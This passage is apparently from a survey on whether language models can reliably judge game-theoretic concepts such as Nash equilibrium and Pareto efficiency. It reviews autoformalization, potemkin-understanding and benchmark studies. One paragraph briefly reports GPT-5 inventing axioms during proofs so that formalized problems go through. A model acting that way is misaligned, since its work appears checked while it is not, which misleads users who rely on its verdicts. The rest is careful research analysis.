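|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | (20,2) | 22 | 2 |
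| (1,3) | (10,3) | 13 | 3 |
| (3,1) | (30,1) | 31 | 1 |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |

Each driver still ranks the outcomes in the same order, so the same two cells are pure equilibria and the same three cells are efficient. The mixed equilibrium is also the same, because P1 is now indifferent when 10 + 10q = 30q, which again gives q = 1/2.

The other verdicts change. Three outcomes used to tie for the highest total, and now (30,1) wins alone. Rawlsian maximin used to select the outcome in which both drivers swerve, and now it selects the one in which only P1 does. The crash is the only outcome left with equal payoffs. Nothing has happened to the drivers, so these three standards make sense only if the payoffs are on a scale that allows comparisons between people. (Total welfare needs a little less. Adding 10 to all of P1's payoffs raises every total equally and leaves the winners alone, but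 it upsets equality and Rawlsian maximin.)

Envy-freeness avoids this problem because each person compares bundles using only their own values. If Ana rated the goods at 450, 200 and 350 instead of 45, 20 and 35, she would envy the same bundles. But the allocation in which she and Ben each get a value of 35 would become (350, 35), which is far from equal. In the original example, each person's values add up to 100. That makes the numbers look comparable, but it assumes that getting all the goods is worth the same to both people.

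Rescaling a player's payoffs unevenly can change a mixed equilibrium. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) studies transformations that act on each player's payoffs separately, strategy by strategy. Only positive affine ones, which multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant, preserve the set of Nash equilibria in every game. If P1's best payoff in Chicken rises from 3 to 100 and the others stay the same, P1's ranking of the outcomes, the pure equilibria and the efficient cells don't change. But P1 is now indifferent when 1 + q = 100q, where q is the probability that P2 swerves, so P2 swerves with probability 1/99 in the mixed equilibrium.

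A grader needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes to judge which cells of the payoff matrix are pure Nash equilibria and which are Pareto efficient. This is useful because verbal descriptions often give only a ranking.

### From a description to a game

Researchers call the translation of ordinary language into a formal representation *autoformalization*. A grader that reads a verbal description has to do something similar before it can check anything, though studies of autoformalization don't measure how well models play games or judge behavior.

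Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, describe their work as the first to apply autoformalization to game theory. They gave GPT-4o general rules in the programming language Prolog, one worked example (the Prisoner's Dilemma), and a new description to translate. A solver checked the syntax and returned any errors for GPT-4o to correct. The 110 descriptions covered five two-by-two games, and most replaced the textbook story with a new one, for example about politicians or businesses. GPT-4o's code was valid in 98% of cases and had the right meaning in 88%. It got every textbook story right. With new stories, after the researchers excluded a few incomplete or ambiguous descriptions, it was right 90% of the time when the description included numerical payoffs and 83% when it didn't. Most errors in meaning were misplaced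 payoffs. Without the worked example, GPT-4o couldn't translate even the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

The same three researchers then built GAMA, a system that runs the translated games and checks the results automatically. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios*, report these rates of correct meaning:

| | With numerical payoffs | Without |
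|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all five games | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, all five games | 86% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Matching Pennies | 68.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o, Matching Pennies | 90.9% | 30.2% |

In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. Mensfelt and colleagues suspect that the low scores came from descriptions that give the winner but omit that the other player loses. If so, the models failed partly because they had to guess a missing fact. Some of the other failures were programming errors, such as code that ran until it needed a payoff rule that wasn't there.

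When a description had no numbers, GAMA could check only whether the model's invented payoffs had the right order, so a translation can pass the check and still lead a grader to the wrong verdict on total welfare or on a repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs from highest to lowest must be for defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 pass, and so do 7, 3, 1 and 0. But with the second set, a lone defection has the highest total (7, against 6 for mutual cooperation), and the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation only if δ is at least 2/3.

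Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, point out that a description is consistent with a whole family of games. Their system, GameInterpreter, translates descriptions into game trees, which can represent sequential moves and information that some players lack. Hidden information caused most of the trouble. A tree for rock-paper-scissors has to put one player's move first, so it needs an *information set*, a group of positions that a player can't tell apart, to show that the second player doesn't know what the first one chose. If a model leaves out the information set, the second player sees the first move and can always win.

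GPT-4o often made this kind of mistake until Deng and colleagues added a separate stage for working out what each player knows. With error correction alone, it produced at least one correct game tree in five tries for only 2 of the 11 games with hidden information. Adding the stage raised that to all 11, and the number of correct trees for rock-paper-scissors rose from zero to five out of five. But all five tries were correct for only 4 of those 11 games, compared with all 7 of the games without hidden information. For Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker and the largest game in the test, two of the five trees were correct.

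GameInterpreter also correctly translated all 112 descriptions from an earlier version of the Mensfelt dataset, 102 of them on the first try. The procedure allowed up to five attempts and stopped at the first success, and Deng and colleagues checked the trees by hand. A grader would not be told which attempt was right, so its accuracy would likely be closer to the first-try rate of 91%.

All of these rates come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better on games this small. There are more recent figures for related tasks. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had models translate claims about what agents can guarantee whatever the others do, which is the idea behind a security level. GPT-5.4 translated 69% of 218 test sentences correctly with instructions alone and 86% when the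 prompt included examples. Some sentences have two legitimate readings, and a translation had to include both to count as correct. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" might mean that each rover can do so by itself or that the rovers can do so by working together.

### Errors that a solver can't catch

Turning a description into a formal game lets an ordinary program do the remaining analysis exactly. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model reads a scenario, identifies two players, proposes up to ten strategies for each, and assigns payoffs to every combination. A program then finds the Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal outcomes. With ten strategies per player, the model has to make up 200 payoffs, and if they don't fit the scenario, the program's results may have little to do with the real situation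 even when its calculations are correct.

People make such mistakes too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a paper that the same researchers had released earlier that year. The first version described different payoffs from the ones in their program, and it compared models with a target bluffing rate of 0.340. When the researchers solved the game that the models had actually played, they found an equilibrium rate of 2/3, so under the old target a model that bluffed at the correct rate would have seemed to bluff too often.

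Testing a translation against examples of play catches some errors but can miss rules that rarely come up. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) introduced a method in which a language model writes a game's rules as code, which a planning program then uses to search for good moves. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), Aguilar Martín left one tiebreak rule out of the description of a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. Code without the rule could still agree perfectly with a sample of random games. If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, the chance that it never comes up in N games is (1 − r)ᴺ, which for this rule is about 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100. An agent that planned with the incomplete rules won 40% of its games against one with the full rules, compared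 with about half expected in an even match.

The GPT-5-series models in these tests were good at encoding rules they were given, but they never inferred the missing rule from examples, even when Aguilar Martín supplied examples chosen to reveal it. A grader that must reconstruct the rules from a log may therefore produce rules that fit the whole log but are wrong about the deviation that matters.

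A second model can check the translation, but results so far are mixed. Aruta and colleagues compared six model judges with human experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, agreed most with the experts, at 0.59. GPT-5.4, the study's best translator when given examples, reached only 0.24 as a judge. It tended to reject good translations over harmless name changes, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged". The sample deliberately included many cases on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases would be higher.

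Model judges can also be too lenient. *Do LLMs Game Formalization* (2026) studied logic problems that models translated into the proof language Lean and then solved. When translation and proof were separate steps, GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms during the proof, which the researchers could detect by comparing the two steps. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first step, and a model judge failed to detect the errors. The resulting proofs could still be valid, because Lean only checks whether a conclusion follows from the premises it is given. It doesn't compare those premises with the original text.

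Mistakes can also happen after the solver has finished. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026) describes ToolPoker, in which a language model plays poker with the help of a solver. It did almost as well as the standard solving method, finishing 3 chips behind per 100 games. Sometimes the model entered the cards incorrectly, and sometimes it received the right move from the solver but played a different one.

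## Defining a concept and applying it

In the matrix-game experiment, GPT-3 could define Pareto-optimality but couldn't apply it reliably.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could apply concepts that they could define. It covered 32 concepts, nine of them from game theory. The models defined nearly all the concepts correctly. But for the game-theory concepts they could define, they misjudged whether an example fit the concept about 21% of the time, on average. They failed 42% of the time at editing an example so that it did or didn't fit, and 71% of the time at constructing an example to specification. The yes-or-no task matters most here because it is close to grading. The model is given the name of a concept but no definition, and must give a verdict.

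### Why a definition is good evidence about people

Teachers ask for definitions because a student who can define a concept well can usually use it too. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute this to people's misunderstandings being few and following patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in the haikus they write. A short exam can therefore rule out such misunderstandings.

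Formally, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f: X → {0,1} that marks each string as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*, so no person can answer every question in S correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

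In Murphy's version of Chicken, the outcome (7,2) is Pareto-efficient even though (6,6) has a higher total payoff. The crash at (0,0) is inefficient.

| Interpretation of "Pareto-efficient" | Definition | Verdict on (7,2) | Verdict on (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | right | right | right |
| Confused with highest total welfare | wrong | wrong | right |
| Correct in words, highest total in practice | right | wrong | right |

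If people only ever fall into the first two rows, asking for a definition is enough to tell who understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call the third row a *potemkin*, after the fake villages, because the answers on the keystone are correct but the concept is misinterpreted elsewhere. Exams written for people are valid tests of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, and a model in the third row breaks that condition.

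The paper's opening example comes from poetry. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". In a separate query, it recognized that the two words don't rhyme.

The premise about people is open to doubt. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, points out that students do memorize definitions and pass exams without being able to use the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, so their study can't establish that the models' pattern of errors is unlike people's. They showed examples of mistakes that people wouldn't typically make, but they had selected those examples for that purpose. A developer choosing a grader can leave that dispute aside, because a correct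 definition didn't guarantee correct verdicts, and that finding holds even if some students have the same problem.

### The game-theory tasks

The nine concepts were pure Nash equilibrium, mixed Nash equilibrium, Pareto optimality, best response, strict dominance, weak dominance, iterated dominance, zero-sum games and symmetric games. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Iterated dominance means repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. Only some of the nine are standards a grader might apply to behavior, since the last two describe the game itself.

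The researchers checked the definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of the 224 that the seven models wrote across all three subject areas. The other areas were literary techniques and psychological biases. Each model then faced three tasks on the game-theory concepts:

- Classification. Economics PhD students wrote five true and five false instances of each concept, 90 in all, and the model answered yes or no to each.
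- Editing. The model changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, ten times per concept.
- Generation. The model produced one example per concept under added conditions, such as a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes.

A program graded the edits and the generated examples. In one item from the published data in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, John and Alexa are going on a date and can each dress up or down. If they dress differently, each gets −10. If both dress down, each gets 5, and if both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3. The task is to make the game symmetric, which can be done by giving them the same payoff when both dress up. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL both answered with a matrix that still contained the uneven pair (2, −3).

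### Results

The table shows how often each model failed on game-theory concepts that it had defined correctly.

| Model | Wrong classifications | Failed edits | Failed generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 31% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.5% | 39% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.5% | 40% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 36% | 78% |
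| Qwen2-VL | 26.5% | 51% | 100% |

The first column halves the published numbers. Mancoridis and colleagues report a "potemkin rate", which for yes-or-no questions is 2 × (1 − accuracy), so that guessing scores 1. There is a reasonable case for doubling the error rate, since a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer gets about half of those questions right, and doubling then gives the share of questions it didn't know. But according to the LessWrong post, doubling makes the numbers look bigger and harder to interpret. Readers can easily take a potemkin rate of 0.55 to mean 55% wrong answers, when it means about 27%.

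That 0.55 is the rate for classification over all three subject areas. The rates for generation and editing are both 0.40, and those are ordinary failure rates, because guessing rarely produces a valid example. The main results therefore make classification look like the hardest task, although the models gave a higher share of correct answers there than on the other two. (The version in the conference proceedings prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate in its main results. The seven models' rates average 0.55, and the appendix of the same version also has 0.55.)

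Game theory accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the pooled editing rate mostly reflects game theory. The pooled rates for classification and generation describe it less well. Game theory was the easiest of the three areas in classification, where 21% of answers were wrong, compared with 27% for literary techniques and 35% for psychological biases, but it was by far the hardest in generation.

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in this part of the study, made classification errors in game theory 9% of the time, half as often as the next best model. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model, was wrong 23.5% of the time, which is decent evidence that working through a problem before answering helps with this kind of verdict. R1 had no such advantage with psychological biases, where it was wrong 41% of the time and V3 35%. Checking a game is mostly arithmetic once one has the definition,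 while deciding whether a Reddit post shows naive cynicism requires more interpretation.

A user could ask a model for more than a definition before trusting it, and Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this for the models that beat chance. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it answered ten further classification questions correctly. Models that had given a correct definition met this standard 19% of the time. The figure rose to 40% when they also had to get four classifications right first. If errors fell at random, a model that is wrong 27% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 4% of the time, so the errors probably cluster in particular concepts. If so, good performance on one concept is weak evidence about another, even within game theory.

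### Models judging their own examples

A model might consistently apply a slightly wrong concept, or it might apply different concepts on different occasions. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own example was an instance. The researchers doubled the rate at which these judgments disagreed with the model's original labels and called the result *incoherence*. A score of 0 means the judgments always matched the labels, and 1 is the score expected from guessing.

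| Model | Incoherence, all areas | Incoherence, game theory |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The reasoning models (o1-mini, o3-mini and R1) were far more consistent than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In game theory, o3-mini was inconsistent about 1% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini and Qwen2-VL also did well without it.

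The two worst scores have a possible explanation that has little to do with game theory. Half of the examples were non-instances, so a model that answered yes to everything would score exactly 1. Claude's 1.04 and GPT-4o's 0.88 are close to that. In one of the items that Stanford AIMS Lab displays, GPT-4o wrote a non-example of iterated dominance:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
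| **Down** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |

The game is a good non-example because neither player has a dominated strategy to delete. Up is better for the first player against Left, Down is better against Right, and the second player's best choice also depends on what the first does. GPT-4o's text ended by calling the scenario a non-example, but the lab lists the model's later verdict as incorrect, which presumably means that it answered yes. Since the conclusion was already in the text it was given, the model probably had trouble with the question more than with dominance.

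The same feature makes the good scores less impressive. In the items shown, models usually explain their examples at length and state whether they qualify, so a judge could agree just by reading the stated conclusion. Models also choose their own cases, often famous ones. For pure Nash equilibrium, o3-mini wrote out the Prisoner's Dilemma and identified mutual defection, which it could have recalled from a textbook. But it didn't always pick easy cases. In its non-example of strict dominance, one strategy tied with another against one of the opponent's actions and beat it against the other. This is weak dominance, which narrowly fails the definition of strict dominance.

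A model can also apply a concept consistently but incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an example of the pseudocertainty effect, in which people treat a conditional outcome as certain. Its example offered a choice between a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and a 75% chance of reaching a second stage with a guaranteed $1,000. Claude described the two options as equally likely to pay out, but the second is three times as likely to, so preferring it is sensible and doesn't show the effect. Claude then accepted the example as valid, which the test counts as a success. Qwen2-VL's overall results show a similar pattern. It disagreed with itself on only 3% of its game-theory examples, yet it misjudged 26.5% of the PhD students' examples and failed every generation task. A grader that always substituted total welfare for Pareto efficiency could get a perfect self-consistency score.

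Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a broader automatic test on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. After a model answered a question correctly, it wrote and answered related questions, then made versions of its answers that contained a subtle error. It then graded both the original and altered answers. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't count cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. However, the figure could include calculation mistakes that don't reflect a misunderstanding of the concept. Reasoning models had no clear advantage. The grades differed from the expected ones 33% of the time for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that a better model writes subtler errors, which are harder for it to detect.

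### Errors in the test itself

Ten examples per concept are too few to draw conclusions about any single concept. A grader that is right 80% of the time would have about an 11% chance of a perfect score on ten questions and a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. The paper doesn't report results by concept, so readers can't tell how the 21% error rate splits among Nash equilibrium, Pareto optimality and the other seven. Across all nine concepts, each model's classification error rate has a standard error of about four or five percentage points. R1 and V3 are far enough apart to distinguish with that margin, but most of the models are too close to rank.

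Wrong labels matter most for the best models. Three psychologists voted on each label for the psychological biases, but Mancoridis and colleagues describe no second check of the PhD students' game-theory examples. If 5% of those labels were wrong, a perfect grader would appear to err 5% of the time, which is more than half of R1's 9% error rate. Label errors on that scale couldn't explain the other models' error rates of 18% to 26.5%.

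The automatically graded tasks have more visible problems. For symmetric games, a prompt could require every number in the payoff matrix to be unique, counting both players' payoffs together. No symmetric game can meet that condition, because both players get the same payoff for playing A against B, so every number appears at least twice. In the John and Alexa item, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that both would get 2 if they dressed up, 5 if they dressed down and −10 if they dressed differently. That is a symmetric game, but the data list the answer as incorrect. The lab's page shows only the opening of long answers, so the answer may contain a mistake further on. Gemini also failed all its generation tasks, and it may have failed some of them because the checker had trouble reading its answers.

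Some generation tasks also require a lot of calculation. Building a game whose mixed equilibrium has a given probability means solving for payoffs that make the other player indifferent, and a model could understand the concept and still get this wrong. The 71% failure rate for generation is therefore the least trustworthy of the three figures. It is also the least relevant to graders.

### What later work adds

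All the models in the study came out in 2024 or January 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Current models are much better at mathematics, and R1's result suggests that they would make far fewer errors on small games. Pan and colleagues' reasoning models were nearly perfect, which also suggests this, although their prompts stated the rule explicitly.

The gap also appears in newer studies of other tasks. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested how well models play, rather than judge, Hotelling games, in which competing sellers choose positions in a market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 18.5% to 33% of cases, depending on the setup, but carried one out in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini acted correctly in up to 26% of cases.

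Giving a model the knowledge it lacks fixes some of its errors. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, matches questions that require the same knowledge but are increasingly hard to apply it to. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37% of errors at the lowest level to 77% at the highest. Putting the relevant knowledge in the prompt fixed most errors at the middle level. At the highest level, accuracy with that knowledge still ranged from 63% to 94% across eight models, and adding statements about how to apply it raised accuracy by another 3 to 15 points. The benchmark measures question answering, so these figures don't carry over to graders, but they suggest that a definition in the prompt will help most when it is simple to apply.

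Models may grasp definitions less reliably than the 94.2% suggests, because writing a good definition is easier than recognizing a subtly bad one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models could tell when a term was used in the wrong context. When the context was right, they were unreliable at judging the definition and sometimes rejected correct ones. The same problem could arise in game theory, where many definitions differ by only a word or two, such as those of strict and weak dominance or the two meanings of maximin.

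Researchers also disagree about what a failure to apply a concept reveals. Mancoridis and colleagues call the apparent understanding an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, start from research on the internal workings of language models, which shows that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. In their account, these mechanisms build on one another's output, and no single one directs the process. People's abilities to explain a concept and to use it usually go together, but in a model different mechanisms may be responsible for each. A model can have a sound procedure but use a cruder one, and it can reach a correct answer through a shortcut. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a wrong verdict from a grader doesn't prove that it lacks the concept, and a different prompt might bring out the better procedure. A correct explanation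 attached to a verdict would also be weak evidence that the explanation produced the verdict.

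## Judging Nash equilibrium

Most studies of language models and Nash equilibrium ask a model to find an equilibrium, or have it play a game and compare its moves with equilibrium play. Checking whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium is a different task.

Matching pennies shows how finding an equilibrium, checking one and playing one differ. Each player shows heads or tails, and P1 wins 1 from P2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. A model that has to find the equilibrium must work out those probabilities. A model that checks a profile is given the probabilities and only has to test them. A model that plays just answers "heads" or "tails", and since both fit equilibrium play, a single move doesn't show whether it can identify the equilibrium.

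### Checking a profile step by step

For pure strategies, the check works just as it did in Chicken. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TMGBench*, a collection of two-by-two games for testing language models, include this one:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **A2** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Player A chooses the row and player B the column. At (A2, B1), either player would drop from 2 to 1 by switching alone, so the profile is an equilibrium. The profile (A1, B2) gives each player a higher payoff of 3, but it is not an equilibrium because A could get 4 by switching to A2. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, presented without that name and with mutual defection moved from its usual place in the bottom right corner.

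A mixed profile needs expected payoffs. Suppose that in matching pennies P1 shows heads with probability 0.6 and P2 with probability 0.5.

- Against P2's fair coin, P1 expects 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from heads and also 0 from tails. P1 expects 0 under the profile too, so P1 has nothing to gain.
- Against P1's biased coin, P2 expects −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 from heads and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from tails. P2 expects 0 under the profile and would gain 0.2 by always showing tails.

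The profile is therefore not an equilibrium. P1's coin is the biased one, but only P2 can gain by changing strategy, so a grader that checked only whether P1 could do better would wrongly approve the profile.

The check only has to cover P2's switches to pure actions, not to other mixtures. A mixture's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from its pure actions, so it can't be higher than the best of them. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) gives two equivalent definitions of Nash equilibrium, one that covers every possible deviation and one that covers only pure ones.

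Exploitability adds up what the players could gain. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, write it for zero-sum games as

[maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − pᵀAq] + [pᵀAq − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ]

Here A is the table of P1's payoffs, and p and q are the probabilities with which P1 and P2 choose their actions. P1's expected payoff is pᵀAq under the profile, (Aq)ᵢ if P1 switches to action i, and (pᵀA)ⱼ if P2 switches to action j. The left bracket is the most P1 could gain by switching, and the right bracket is the most P2 could gain. The right bracket contains a minimum because P2 wins whatever P1 loses. With p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the exploitability is [0 − 0] + [0 − (−0.2)] = 0.2.

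The amount a player could gain by switching strategies is often more useful than a yes or a no. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock and paper 33% of the time each and scissors 34% of the time. By the strict definition this isn't an equilibrium, because each player could gain 0.01 by always choosing rock. Few people would want a grader to reject it, but accepting it requires some tolerance, which the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't specify.

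### When checking is hard

In a two-player payoff table with n actions per player, a grader needs 2n expected payoffs to check any profile, pure or mixed. Finding a mixed equilibrium can be much harder. According to a summary by Anagnostides and colleagues, fast methods exist for two-player zero-sum games, but finding an equilibrium in general two-player games is complete for PPAD, a class of problems with no known fast general method.

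But checking is easy only relative to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With 20 players and two actions each, the table has more than a million cells, each containing 20 payoffs.

Some stricter versions of equilibrium are hard to check even with a payoff table. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second action is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by switching alone, even though both would gain by switching together. *Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* rules this out by requiring that each player's action still be a best choice when the other player occasionally chooses the wrong action by mistake. If there is any chance that the other player will choose the first action, choosing it too gives a higher expected payoff.

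Anagnostides and colleagues proved that checking whether a pure profile is perfect in this sense is NP-hard, even with three players who always receive identical payoffs, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP. Finding a perfect equilibrium in such a game is simple, because one can assume a small rate of mistakes and choose the profile with the highest payoff. Checking is harder because the mistakes can follow any pattern, and the checker has to decide whether at least one pattern supports the given profile. They compare this to the fact that anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt.

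Ordinary Nash equilibrium becomes hard to check when the game is described more compactly than in a table. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies games that move between states, partly by chance, for a fixed number of steps. Each player tries to reach certain states and has a strategy represented by a small machine with its own memory. A short description can represent a very large game, since twenty machines with two memory states each have over a million combined states.

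Rajasekaran and Vardi proved that checking a Nash equilibrium in these games is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the description. Checking a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* may be easier, even though the concept is stricter and requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. They showed that this check needs only a modest amount of memory, which puts it in PSPACE, a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are easier. Much of the check can run in parallel, whereas parts of the Nash check must run in sequence.

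These worst-case results don't make a ten-by-ten table hard to check. They do apply when someone gives a grader the code of many interacting agents and asks whether the agents are in equilibrium, and a confident answer then probably comes from a shortcut.

### Listing the equilibria of small games

Mancoridis and colleagues' results don't separate Nash equilibrium from the other concepts they tested, but two benchmarks from 2024 give figures for related skills.

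*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal et al., 2024) tests models with multiple-choice questions on 49 elements of economic decision-making. One element is choosing the best response to an opponent's known action, the basic step in checking an equilibrium. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the 14 models overall, did slightly worse than random guessing on it. Models did better on pure Nash equilibrium than on repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, which the benchmark had treated as a prerequisite. Raman and colleagues took this as a sign that their Nash questions included too few games that deletion alone can solve.

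*TMGBench* comes closer to testing judgment. Wang and colleagues cast the model as a spectator, asked it for a list of outcomes and compared that list with the game's pure equilibria. To get the list exactly right, a model has to accept or reject each of the four outcomes correctly. The games cover all 144 ways for two players to strictly rank four outcomes. Of these, 108 have one pure equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. The table shows how often four models gave the exact list when prompted to reason step by step.

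| Model | One pure equilibrium | Two | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 18% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 25% | 8% |

A model that assumed every game has exactly one equilibrium could score 75% overall, because 108 of the 144 games do. GPT-4o scored 80%. An overall score like this can hide poor performance on the other 36 games, which matter most for a grader because it must accept two different outcomes or reject all four. Reasoning models did far better, with OpenAI's o3-mini scoring 93% and DeepSeek's reasoning model and Qwen3-32B scoring about 98% or 99%, so listing pure equilibria in a plain two-by-two table is no longer a difficult test.

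Telling models to consider each player's perspective in turn, which is roughly how one checks for a Nash equilibrium, had mixed effects. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 72% to nearly 100% on games with one equilibrium but fell from 71% to 47% on games with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 18% to 47% on games with two equilibria but fell from 86% to 68% on games with none.

The answer key marks the last 18 games as having no equilibrium, and a grader could do the same, but each game has one in mixed strategies. A model that listed no cells for these games was right about pure equilibria, but it would be wrong if it told a user that the game has no Nash equilibrium.

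Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn each game into five stories, and several models, including o3-mini, did worse on the stories. The stories themselves may have caused some of the errors. In the story printed for the game above, Sarah owns a coffee shop and Mark owns a chain that may expand nearby. A list of Sarah's preferences ranks keeping prices steady when Mark doesn't expand above keeping them steady when he does, but the payoff table reverses that order. This changes the equilibrium from Sarah keeping prices steady and Mark not expanding to one in which Sarah lowers prices. The narrative that follows uses the table's numbers, so the inconsistency would not have affected a model that saw only the narrative.

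### Finding equilibria in unfamiliar games

Nie and colleagues tested whether a model could work out equilibria that it couldn't have memorized. They generated zero-sum games with random whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9 and no names or stories, then asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, for both players' equilibrium probabilities. The model did well on textbook games, but its success rate on the generated games was 34% for 2×2, 18% for 3×3 and 2% for 5×5.

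| Success rate | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probability on every action | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Safest single action | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on a solver's answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on exploitability | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

The "safest single action" is the pure strategy with the best worst-case payoff, which a player can find without calculating any probabilities. The untrained model did worse than always choosing this action at every game size. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made the model do even worse, and its success rate on 2×2 games fell to 10%.

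The test's standard for success is loose. Nie and colleagues divided exploitability by twice the range of payoffs and accepted anything below 0.10. The range in matching pennies is 2, so the profile with an exploitability of 0.2 scores 0.05 and counts as solved. P1 could show heads almost 70% of the time against an opponent who shows heads half the time and still pass. The loose standard also helps explain why the safest single actions passed in 28% of the 5×5 games, even though a random 5×5 zero-sum game with no tied payoffs has a pure equilibrium only about 4% of the time (25 × 4! × 4!/9!).

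The model also had four attempts at each game, and the scores count only the best one. After training on a solver's answers, its first attempt succeeded in 33% of 5×5 games, compared with 61% for the best of four. A user wouldn't know which attempt to trust without calculating the exploitability of each.

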